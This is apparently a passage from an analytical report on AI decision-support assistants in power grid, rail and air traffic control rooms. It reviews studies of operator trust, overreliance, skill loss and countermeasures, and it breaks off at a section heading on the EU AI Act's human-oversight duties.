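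Some records should still keep operators' names, because a detailed log can protect operators by showing, for example, that a warning reached them too late to act on. A company could reasonably keep names in a restricted log for investigating incidents and replace them with codes in the training copy. Exact times should also be removed from the training copy where the training does not need them. The company and its operators should agree in advance who may open the restricted log, for what purpose, and how long the company will keep it.

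### Standardising now or waiting

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey of grid operators in which 40 percent had difficulty integrating new tools with older systems, and 40 percent had difficulty standardising data access and interfaces. Some operators had several incomplete copies of the same data.

Common definitions would also make tests comparable. Suppose operators accept 60 percent of an assistant's plans unchanged, edit 20 percent and refuse 20 percent. One supplier could count the edited plans as accepted and report 80 percent acceptance, while another with identical results could count them as rejected and report 60. AI4REALNET's shared scenarios and performance measures can prevent this within the project, but a grid company comparing commercial products would need the suppliers to use the same definitions.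 Waiting to agree on them would also lose information, because nobody can reliably add the reasons for this year's rejections later.

Standardising now is risky because the standard would probably copy the tools already in use. Many of these let people accept or reject advice, as ADA-PMB does. But in the intraday pattern, an operator accepts part of a plan, holds one substation's configuration fixed and requests a new search. If the standard reply were only "yes" or "no", the record would lose the most informative part of that exchange, and suppliers would have less reason to support such exchanges.

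Standards can be changed later, but doing so takes work. ENTSO-E's grid profiles are still changing. *Network Code (NC) profiles* (2026) lists one release approved in September 2025 and another agreed in March 2026. At its 2024 interoperability tests, ENTSO-E checked whether different versions were compatible, and participants discussed a tool for converting between them.

A common format also wouldn't make trained agents interchangeable. An agent trained to switch substations in France may connect perfectly to a Dutch control room but still give useless advice, because it hasn't been trained on the Dutch grid. Each company would still need to train and test agents on its own network.

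Companies should probably standardise the stable parts of the record first, including identifiers, times, software versions, the list of options in the order shown, and a reply that can be an acceptance, a refusal, an edit or a new constraint. Recording reasons and uncertainty needs more experimentation. Companies should start with detailed categories of reasons and keep the operator's own words. Engineers can later merge "crew on site" and "switch under repair" into "substation unavailable", but they could not split the broad category if operators had recorded only that.

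CEN's workshop agreements offer a practical model. More than 40 participants, including control centres and infrastructure operators, helped to write the two 2023 agreements and tested them in exercises, and the one on incident reports may become the basis of a full European standard. ENTSO-E's joint tests could serve a similar purpose for assistants. They make a format easier for suppliers to implement and show grid companies what the tools can do. A useful first test would give two suppliers' assistants the same record of a rejected plan and check whether both rule out substation North until 18:00.

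## What studies show about operators' trust

Trust is how far an operator believes that an assistant's advice is sound, while reliance is whether the operator acts on it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording people's choices, and the two measures can give very different results.

Suppose an assistant gives 20 recommendations in a simulator and 17 are right. Two operators both rate their trust in it at 70 out of 100, but one accepts all 20 recommendations and the other accepts all except the three wrong ones. Only the second operator would be safe to leave in charge. A third operator might rate their trust at 40 and still accept all 20, because there was no time to check them.

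Recorded choices can mislead too, since an operator who accepts the AI's plan may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Researchers can test for this by having operators choose a plan before they see the advice. If an operator's choice already matched the advice in 14 of the 20 cases, the advice can have changed at most six decisions. But people who have committed to a plan may be less willing to change it than they would be on a normal shift.

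### The workload and usability scales

Many studies of control-room tools use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that measures how demanding a task felt. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six ratings, with good performance counting as low workload. For example, ratings of 60, 10, 70, 50, 30 and 20, in that order, give a workload of 40 out of 100. The average doesn't show the 70 for time pressure, which could be the most important rating for a control room.

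The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, five positive and five negative, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A positive statement scores the rating minus 1, and a negative one scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A user who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 gets 30 × 2.5 = 75. The score describes how easy the tool seemed to use, so a tool with a clear screen can score well even if it gives bad advice.

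### TenneT's senior operators and GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions, TenneT's tool for finding switching plans, with all eight of its users at the time, all senior operators. Each operator had a separate session in the control room, and three returned for a second session.

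| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | 11 small tasks, with help counting as partial success |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Questionnaire about AI decision support |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | SUS |
| Workload | 0 | 3 | NASA-TLX |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 | Match between expected and recorded steps |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 | Similarity between the operators' steps |

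In the first session, the researchers led each operator through the 11 tasks, with a list of the correct actions for each task. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. This is good evidence that the operators can find their way around the tool, but the session didn't test whether they make better decisions about the grid.

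The total trust score of 69.2 combines several attitudes. The operators had little experience with AI tools and differed on how much transparency they needed. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work but neutral about relying on it. That neutrality is probably the most relevant finding for a control room, but the total doesn't show it. The questionnaire was also largely about AI decision support in general, so the score doesn't measure trust in GridOptions alone.

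For the second session, the researchers chose two operators who had done excellently on the tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. They added a third who had done less well, to check whether performance on the tasks made a difference. The three worked freely through a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, then filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, and the SUS, a usability questionnaire. Their only lukewarm usability ratings were for how well the tool was integrated.

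A workload score of zero means the task felt about as easy as the scale allows. That is plausible for a short, calm session with a familiar tool, but we can infer little from it about a shift with several overloads. The study's stated purpose is to provide a baseline for later tools, and a score of zero is a problem for that purpose because no later tool can score lower.

The last two measures in the table are new. The researchers calculated them with the Joint Control Framework, a method for mapping shared work onto a timeline, which Koster and colleagues also used to design their interaction patterns. "Design accuracy" compares the steps the designers expected with the steps operators took. "Consistency across users" compares the operators with each other. The recorded pattern had 20 steps. Operators chose the forecast data, found the congested hours under the default plan and checked which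 equipment was overloaded. They examined the proposed plans in the same way, then opened a drawing to see the exact switching actions. The only variation was that operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the actions.

The operators looked at the line loadings before settling on a plan, which is encouraging. But both measures cover only the order of the steps, not the quality of the decision. An operator who opened every expected table, overlooked a red cell and chose a bad plan would still score 100 for design accuracy.

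Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tests included a poor suggestion from the AI. This is the study's most serious limit, because the results would look much the same for a careful operator and for one who accepts everything. The researchers also note that a stressful situation might produce different scores, and that people with less trust might check the tool more. The group of operators was small, and several of the researchers work at TenneT, which developed the tool.

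Anyone who wants to use the scores as a baseline should ask for the raw data. Four perfect results and an average of 90 imply a standard deviation of at least 10 for task success, but the paper gives 6.1.

### The Politecnico di Torino experiment

The GridOptions study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the operators would have done without the tool. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with and without AI support, though with students. In a project with Politecnico di Torino, 47 chemical engineering graduate students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. (The paper gives the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.) Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and one group also had a box with suggestions from an AI system.

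The system combined two models. The researchers built the first from expert knowledge. It identified the fault, sometimes before an alarm went off, and displayed the relevant step of the procedure. The second model, trained with reinforcement learning, suggested an exact setting, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve. As a safeguard, the software showed this setting only if it fell within a range calculated by the first model. Participants acknowledged the suggestion and made the change themselves.

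Each student went through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the student had to regulate the nitrogen by hand. In the hardest scenario, the student faced a flood of alarms while the reactor was in danger of overheating. The researchers collected questionnaires, control logs, eye movements and smartwatch readings.

The group with AI reacted sooner, resolved problems faster and followed the operating procedures more accurately. It also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX. However, the final outcomes for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, so the faster responses did not clearly make the plant safer.

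The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness. Its abstract and conclusion describe an improvement, but its detailed results and discussion report lower awareness in the group with AI. Students rated their own understanding and the demands of the situation, and answered questions about monitoring, planning and intervening. The group with AI scored lower on both measures. The detailed results seem more credible because other data are consistent with them. Students with AI looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures, and opened fewer diagrams of the plant.

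Following advice may not always reduce awareness. Within the AI group, the students who followed the suggested settings most closely tended to have better awareness, although they reported a higher workload. These may have been more capable students who could follow the advice and keep track of the plant at the same time.

The advice was hardest to use during the flood of alarms, when the students needed it most. At that point, the group with AI became less accurate and reported a higher workload. The best setting for the reactor kept changing, so by the time a student had entered one value, the system might already be suggesting another. Dispatchers using Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB have a similar problem when many conflicts arise at once.

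Trust ratings also can't replace recorded choices, because they don't reliably show whether someone followed the AI's advice. One student preferred the written procedures, did not follow the AI's advice and failed to control the plant, yet reported more trust in the AI than a student who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first student thought the outcome would have been better with the AI's guidance.

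In the AI group, students who reacted faster also reported more trust. They answered the trust questions after all three scenarios, so a good experience may have produced the trust, rather than trust producing the faster reactions. The experiment involved students at a single simulated plant, and the paper presents the group comparisons mostly as charts of rescaled scores. The study is reasonable evidence that such a tool can speed up inexperienced users, but weaker evidence about professionals.

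### British signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers on British railways have worked with automation for decades. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller can override it by setting a route before ARS does or by turning it off for a section of track. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in.

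In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of rail signalling automation in an experiment. At the highest level, software set the routes from the timetable. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the lowest, the signaller was responsible for every movement. The researchers measured performance, workload and the signaller's activity at each level.

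A researcher watched 21 signallers in four British signalling centres during 24 ninety-minute sessions on ordinary shifts and noted every five seconds what they were doing. All had used ARS for at least five years. On average, they spent 48 percent of the time monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on activities not directly related to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 percent and differed considerably even between people who worked at the same desk at the same time of day.

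The signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral. They agreed that it works well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Even so, only one chose to work without it. The others let it set most routes and stepped in when they thought it necessary. This seems a sensible way to use a tool that is good at routine work, and a low trust score would be weak evidence that the tool had failed.

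The signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to say they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly from those of the signallers who intervened most. This is surprising because laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence influence trust most. One explanation is that railways only install highly reliable equipment, so differences in trust come from how well users can predict what it will do.

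The evidence for this is thin. The comparison was between eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers made 57 comparisons across 19 statements and three kinds of activity. Nine passed the usual 5 percent significance test, but about three would pass by chance alone. Cause and effect are also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may know when to leave it alone, but those who rarely intervene may have had fewer chances to discover what they misunderstand. Trust made no detectable difference to how much time signallers spent monitoring.

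### Controllers and advice in their own style

If operators trust what they understand, they may accept advice more easily when it matches the way they already work. Air traffic researchers call this match "strategic conformance". They have studied it in conflicts, where two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other and the controller has to redirect at least one.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice that either matched or did not match their own way of solving a conflict. The matching advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. In a smaller experiment with nine trainees, the difference in acceptance was similar in size but not statistically significant.

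Even so, the professionals rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 percent, according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's description of a follow-up project. Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way each time, or they may judge a solution more harshly when they think it comes from a machine. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn designed simulations with 14 controllers to separate these two explanations from a third, the way the interface displays the advice.

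Professionals rejected almost a quarter of their own solutions when these were replayed to them. An assistant whose advice they reject a quarter of the time therefore isn't necessarily giving bad advice. But the figure comes from one air traffic control task, so it can't serve as a target for grids or railways.

Later research used machine learning to produce the matching advice. For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: personal advice based on their own solutions, group advice based on everyone's, and optimised advice that ignored their preferences. They could accept the advice, adjust the suggested heading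 or choose a different solution.

The researchers also measured how far each controller changed the planned distance between the aircraft. This shows more about reliance than a yes or no, because it distinguishes a small correction from a complete change of plan. In one Italian scenario, controllers changed the distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles (1 kilometre) with the optimised advice and 1.62 with the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, they changed it more with the optimised advice (2.02) than with the personal advice (0.70). Ratings of agreement were also inconsistent between the countries.

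This may be partly because the "optimised" advice differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers mostly responded better when the planned distance was close to the one they normally chose. The personal advice also had a weak basis, because each controller had solved each type of conflict only six times and most had varied their solutions. That was too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers derived the advice from patterns in the controllers' solutions.

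Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results support a narrower claim, that controllers prefer advice that matches their usual safety margin. A simple setting for that margin might achieve much of the benefit without a personal model. Grid operators could have a similar setting, such as a preferred maximum line loading, which they could change within limits set by the company.

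The experiment also varied how much the software explained. The simplest display showed only the new heading. A second added a diagram of safe headings and speeds, and a third also stated the reason in words, including the planned distance between the aircraft. More explanation did not increase acceptance of the advice overall, and sometimes reduced it. Controllers who preferred a different distance could see that they disagreed with the advice. This is a bad result for a designer who wants high acceptance, but an operator who rejects a plan for a clear reason is using the explanation properly.

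### Operator trials in 2025 and 2026

AI4REALNET's plan would test trust more thoroughly than any of the studies so far. Its 62 measures cover the AI's technical performance as well as trust, usability and how well people and software work together. *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns across the 12 scenarios.

The main operator results published so far come from the GridOptions study, which AI4REALNET helped to fund. The two campaigns appear to have no public results yet from grid operators, dispatchers or air traffic controllers, and the CORDIS report covering the period to September 2025 contains none. More results may follow, since LF Energy lists a final software release for March 2027, when the project ends.

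Another European project, CODA, has published results from air traffic control. Its software predicts a controller's mental state and adapts the automation to it. After a workshop, a small simulation and an exercise with controllers, the project reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and positive feedback on situation awareness. Its announcement gives no sample size or effect sizes. The system reached only the second of nine technology readiness levels, so it is still far from use in a control room.

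AI4REALNET also uses programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks to test how well the AI performs under them. The project could run these programs while operators use the assistant and record whether the operators change their choices when the advice gets worse. This would provide evidence of reliance to compare with the trust ratings, including reliance on poor advice, which the GridOptions study did not include.

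## Overreliance and loss of skill

Operators whose AI assistant is right nine times out of ten may also follow it when it is wrong, and over the years they may lose the ability to manage without it. A more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily reduce either danger, because operators see fewer errors and get less practice.

### Counting wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. The most direct measures in this research are two rates:

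overreliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

An operator who accepts everything has an underreliance of 0 and an overreliance of 100 percent. The overall acceptance rate shows neither figure.

In an invented set of 100 congestion decisions, 90 are routine, and an error wastes some money. The other ten arise in unusual conditions, such as a storm during a maintenance outage, and an error could start a cascade of disconnections. To keep the arithmetic simple, each decision has one right and one wrong answer.

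| | Operator alone | Assistant's advice | Operator with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 90 routine cases | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors in 10 unusual cases | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 91 | 91 |

The operator follows 6 of the assistant's 9 wrong recommendations, one in a routine case and five in unusual cases, so overreliance is 67 percent. The operator rejects 3 of the 91 right recommendations, all in routine cases, so underreliance is 3 percent.

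Accuracy has risen from 80 to 91 percent, but serious errors have risen from 2 to 5. The operator makes 14 fewer routine errors but 3 additional serious ones, so the assistant does net harm if a serious error is more than about five times as harmful as a routine one. It could easily be that much worse on a power grid, where a routine error might mean some unnecessary redispatch and a serious one a blackout.

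*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter count that includes only cases where the person's first choice differed from the AI's. Suppose the operator in the example writes down a first choice each time, and these match the choices they made when working alone. In two unusual cases, the operator had already made the same mistake as the assistant, so the advice changed nothing. That leaves 7 wrong recommendations that contradicted the operator, who followed 4 of them, or 57 percent. Right advice contradicted the operator 18 times, and the operator rejected it 3 times, or 17 percent. By the first formula, this operator almost never resists good advice, but by the stricter count they resist it in one of every six cases where it could have helped.

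### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The operator's skill is constant in the table, but real operators get better or worse at the job. The classic account of why is *Ironies of Automation*, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) based on process plants. She pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave those same operators the tasks they cannot automate. The operators must then handle the hardest cases without the practice that the easier ones gave them.

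An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only monitored the automation for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build it by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

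Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly has to replace an automatic system doesn't have that time.

Monitoring the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

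Bainbridge's last irony concerns money. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Most of this concerns machines that act by themselves, but the paper also covers advice. People who follow instructions react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. In 2020, Marot and colleagues listed overreliance and loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls of an assistant in grid control rooms. Operators can lose a lot of practice. If an AI system resolves 980 of 1,000 events a year, as in the earlier example, ten operators handle two events each instead of 100.

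### Wrong advice in control rooms and air traffic

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave professional grid operators or rail dispatchers deliberately wrong plans and measured how many they followed. TenneT's test of GridOptions included no poor suggestions. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error, so they could detect underreliance but not overreliance.

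The closest grid study is a pilot with one person. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) had an expert solve seven problems in a replica control room, each once with an early AI recommender and once without. The expert was free to ignore the advice. Heart-rate measurements pointed to a higher workload with the tool in three problems and a lower workload in one. The evidence was mixed or partial in two others, and the expert solved the seventh too quickly for workload to be measured. A study of one person can't establish how often a recommender adds to workload, but the result is a reminder that operators also have to check the recommendations they receive.

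There is better evidence from air traffic control. In simulations, a tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload while it was reliable. But when the tool was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports a more favourable result. Twenty-four participants handled medium or heavy simulated traffic by hand, with a reliable adviser, and with two unreliable versions of it. Using the adviser improved performance, reduced workload and did not lower situation awareness. The two findings are compatible because an imperfect tool can help on average and still make people worse at the cases it gets wrong, as in the 100 decisions.

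People still think for themselves when advice is available. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with advice that was 90 percent reliable. Using a model of how people decide, the researchers attribute the limited misuse of advice to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. Holding back is probably easier in a laboratory task with thousands of similar decisions than in a control room where wrong advice comes once a month.

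### What medical experiments add

Unlike grid operators, doctors have been tested on how they respond to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments with specialists. In the clearest, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

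| Readers' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still misjudged more than half of the cases in which they were given wrong advice. The effect won't be the same size in daily work, because the error rate was unusually high and no patient depended on the answers.

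People can also miss a problem because the system fails to flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would. Even so, this is probably the medical result that should worry designers of hypervision most, because failing to show a task card for an overload is the same kind of omission.

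Training in AI doesn't make people immune to its bad advice. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, those given flawed advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The problem therefore seems to come partly from taking advice under uncertainty, whoever gives it.

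The direction of these effects should carry over to control rooms, as should the limited protection from expertise. The size of the effects depends on how easily people can check the advice. Grid operators have an advantage over radiologists here, because a power-flow simulation can expose a bad switching plan in seconds. But a bad plan will pass this check if the simulation and the assistant share an error, such as an unrecorded maintenance outage.

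*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which overreliance on complete recommendations grew with repeated use, even when that use was brief and spread over a longer period. Participants could often rely on the advice appropriately in easy decisions but overrelied on it much more in difficult ones. A trial of a new tool on quiet evenings would therefore underestimate overreliance.

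### Does skill fade?

The strongest sign that relying on AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, some before their centres introduced the software and some after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

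This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so differences between the patients in the two periods or a general trend could explain part of the fall. It also does not show whether the loss lasts.

A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table gives the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

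| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they used it. Afterwards, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. But the results are also compatible with a moderate loss, which for the experienced group could be a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The trial left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any decline in finding them.

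Some evidence suggests the opposite effect in beginners. In a retrospective study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI did better in their later, independent work, but six people are far too few to settle the question.

Together, these studies make skill loss a reasonable concern but not an established fact, even in colonoscopy. Applying them to control rooms requires a further inference because the work differs. An endoscopist searches moving images several times a day, while a grid operator builds a plan from forecasts, prices and phone calls, perhaps for a kind of overload that occurs twice a year. If Bainbridge is right that memory depends on use, the operator's rarely used skills should fade faster, but nobody seems to have measured this.

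Grid companies could measure loss of skill by testing operators on simulated overloads, without help, before and after introducing an AI assistant. Suppose operators solve 80 percent of cases at first, and the company wants to detect a fall to 70 percent. By the standard formula (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall), it needs about 290 cases in each round. For eight operators, that is 37 cases each, or about 12 hours per operator per round at 20 minutes a case. The company would need more cases than this because results from the same operator tend to be similar. It has to run the first round before introducing the assistant because it can't recover that baseline afterwards.

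### Showing evidence and constraints

The first countermeasure is to give operators something to check the advice against. In the experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues described earlier, people who saw evidence for and against the options decided more accurately but rejected slightly more good advice. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that helped. Explanations that showed similar examples or highlighted important features had no effect. Most of these results come from beginners, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used laypeople or crowd workers.

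In *Ecological interface design*, the test closest to a control room, 16 participants supervised automated advice for simulated air traffic. The display showed which manoeuvres were open to an aircraft and which would cause a conflict. It significantly improved the detection and diagnosis of faulty advice in a complex traffic scenario. Such a display shows the limits of the situation itself rather than explaining the advice, so people can notice when the advice does not fit. A grid version would put planned outages and line loadings next to the proposed plan, so an operator could see whether a line the plan relies on will be out of service.

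The comparison gives operators more to read. If it adds three minutes to each decision, an operator who makes 20 such decisions in a shift spends an extra hour on it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people commit to an answer, or at least think about the problem, before they can use the AI's recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that improved reliance. A gentle prompt may not be enough. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested reflective questions meant to make people challenge the AI's reasoning, but users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

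Deciding in full and then checking in full takes longer than doing either alone. Bainbridge cites a 1980 report of a study in which the whole system performed worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB can take up to a minute to calculate a recommendation, and the dispatcher could use that time to enter which train should go first. A recommendation that matches the entry may need little further checking, while a mismatch shows the dispatcher where to look. The entry also provides the first choice that the stricter reliance formulas require, which makes this the countermeasure most worth trying first. It won't help when the dispatcher and the software both work from the same outdated forecast.

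### Displaying uncertainty

The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to show users how uncertain the AI is. Raees and Papangelis list displayed uncertainty as having no effect, while *Engaging with AI* reports that confidence levels helped users follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. One likely reason for such differences is that confidence levels are useful only to the extent that they separate good advice from bad.

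In the set of 100 decisions, suppose the assistant marks 15 recommendations as uncertain, including 6 of the 9 wrong ones. An operator who spends ten extra minutes on each marked case needs two and a half hours, compared with almost 17 hours for checking all 100. But the other three wrong recommendations are unmarked, and the operator may now check them less carefully than before. If they are among the unusual cases, the display could fail to flag the most dangerous errors. Companies should therefore count how many wrong recommendations the assistant made with high confidence, and show uncertainty only if that number is small.

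### Planted errors in training

Operators who have never seen the assistant fail have little reason to check it. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* cites a flight-simulation study of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard contrary information. Participants who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system's advice did better than a control group. The study supports teaching operators about the bias, but it is only indirect evidence for planting errors for them to catch. A course alone is not enough, since the trained physicians still followed bad advice.

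Planted errors belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the failure rate of a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. On a live grid, an operator could also accept a planted bad plan, and it could then be carried out.

Trainers need to consider how many errors to plant in a session. If the assistant is wrong 9 percent of the time, a session of 20 randomly chosen cases has a 15 percent chance of including no errors. Planting two keeps the rate realistic and guarantees some practice. Planting six, close to the rate in the mammogram experiment, would give operators more practice per hour but could teach them to reject good advice. Trainers should then tell them how often the real assistant is wrong, and in which situations. The main drawback is that simulator training takes operators away from the control room.

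Adding a second person seems to help less than expected. In the same flight-simulation study, two-person crews were as susceptible to automation bias as individuals. In Deutsche Bahn's planned workflow, a dispatcher and then a signaller accept a recommendation. If both see the same advice, their approvals should therefore not count as two independent checks. Another flight study found that making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. This could also work in a control room if operators have enough time to check what they are responsible for.

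### Shifts without the tool

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was unrealistic. Marot and colleagues similarly recommend regular manual problem-solving for grid operators. The idea is sensible, but none of the skill studies above tested it. The Norwegian trial removed the AI only once, at the end, so it doesn't show whether regular periods without AI would prevent skill loss.

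The immediate loss in accuracy is easier to estimate. If the operator in the example makes 10 of the 100 decisions without the assistant, the expected number of right decisions drops from 91 to 89.9. Routine errors rise from 4 to 5.4, and serious errors fall slightly, from 5 to 4.7. This loss is small even before counting any benefit to skill, though it would be larger with an assistant that is also good at unusual cases.

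A company can make practice without the assistant's advice safer by scheduling it on calm shifts and keeping the assistant running in the background, where it can warn of a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out. But calm shifts mostly provide practice in easy cases, so operators need a simulator to prepare for rare events such as a storm that comes once in three years. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Training for such faults has to teach general strategies for diagnosing a problem instead of fixed responses.

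### When false alarms make operators ignore good advice

Operators can also become too suspicious of automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. A study in the same paper found that people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Operators might therefore stop using an assistant meant for emergencies just when they need it.

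First impressions of an AI seem to matter. Raees and Papangelis list a poor one among the things that harmed reliance, and a tool with many false alarms will almost certainly create one. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system used at hundreds of American hospitals. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 percent of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. If each alert independently has an 88 percent chance of being false, there is a 53 percent chance that the first five alerts a new user sees are all false. Few people would then hurry to check the sixth, even though it might be real.

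Ignoring such a system is partly rational, because checking 100 alerts at five minutes each takes more than eight hours and uncovers 12 real cases. The company should raise the threshold for an alert, or show weaker alerts in a list without interrupting anyone, rather than train operators to pay more attention. Either change means it will learn of some real problems later.

Measures against overreliance can also make operators reject more good advice, but some extra rejections are worthwhile. Suppose that after training, the operator in the 100-decision example catches three more of the assistant's dangerous errors but also rejects ten more right recommendations in routine cases. Overreliance falls from 67 to 33 percent, and underreliance rises from 3 to 14 percent. The operator now gets 84 decisions right instead of 91, but makes only 2 serious errors instead of 5. That is the same number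 of serious errors as they would make alone, with 4 fewer routine ones. A company that judged operators by average accuracy, or by how often they accept the advice, would conclude that the training had failed.

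## Legal duties and formal standards for human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main law on how people supervise AI in European control rooms. Its oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems and start in December 2027 at the earliest. Whether an assistant for grid operators is high-risk remains partly open, but most of the advisory tools now in use probably aren't.

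### The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26

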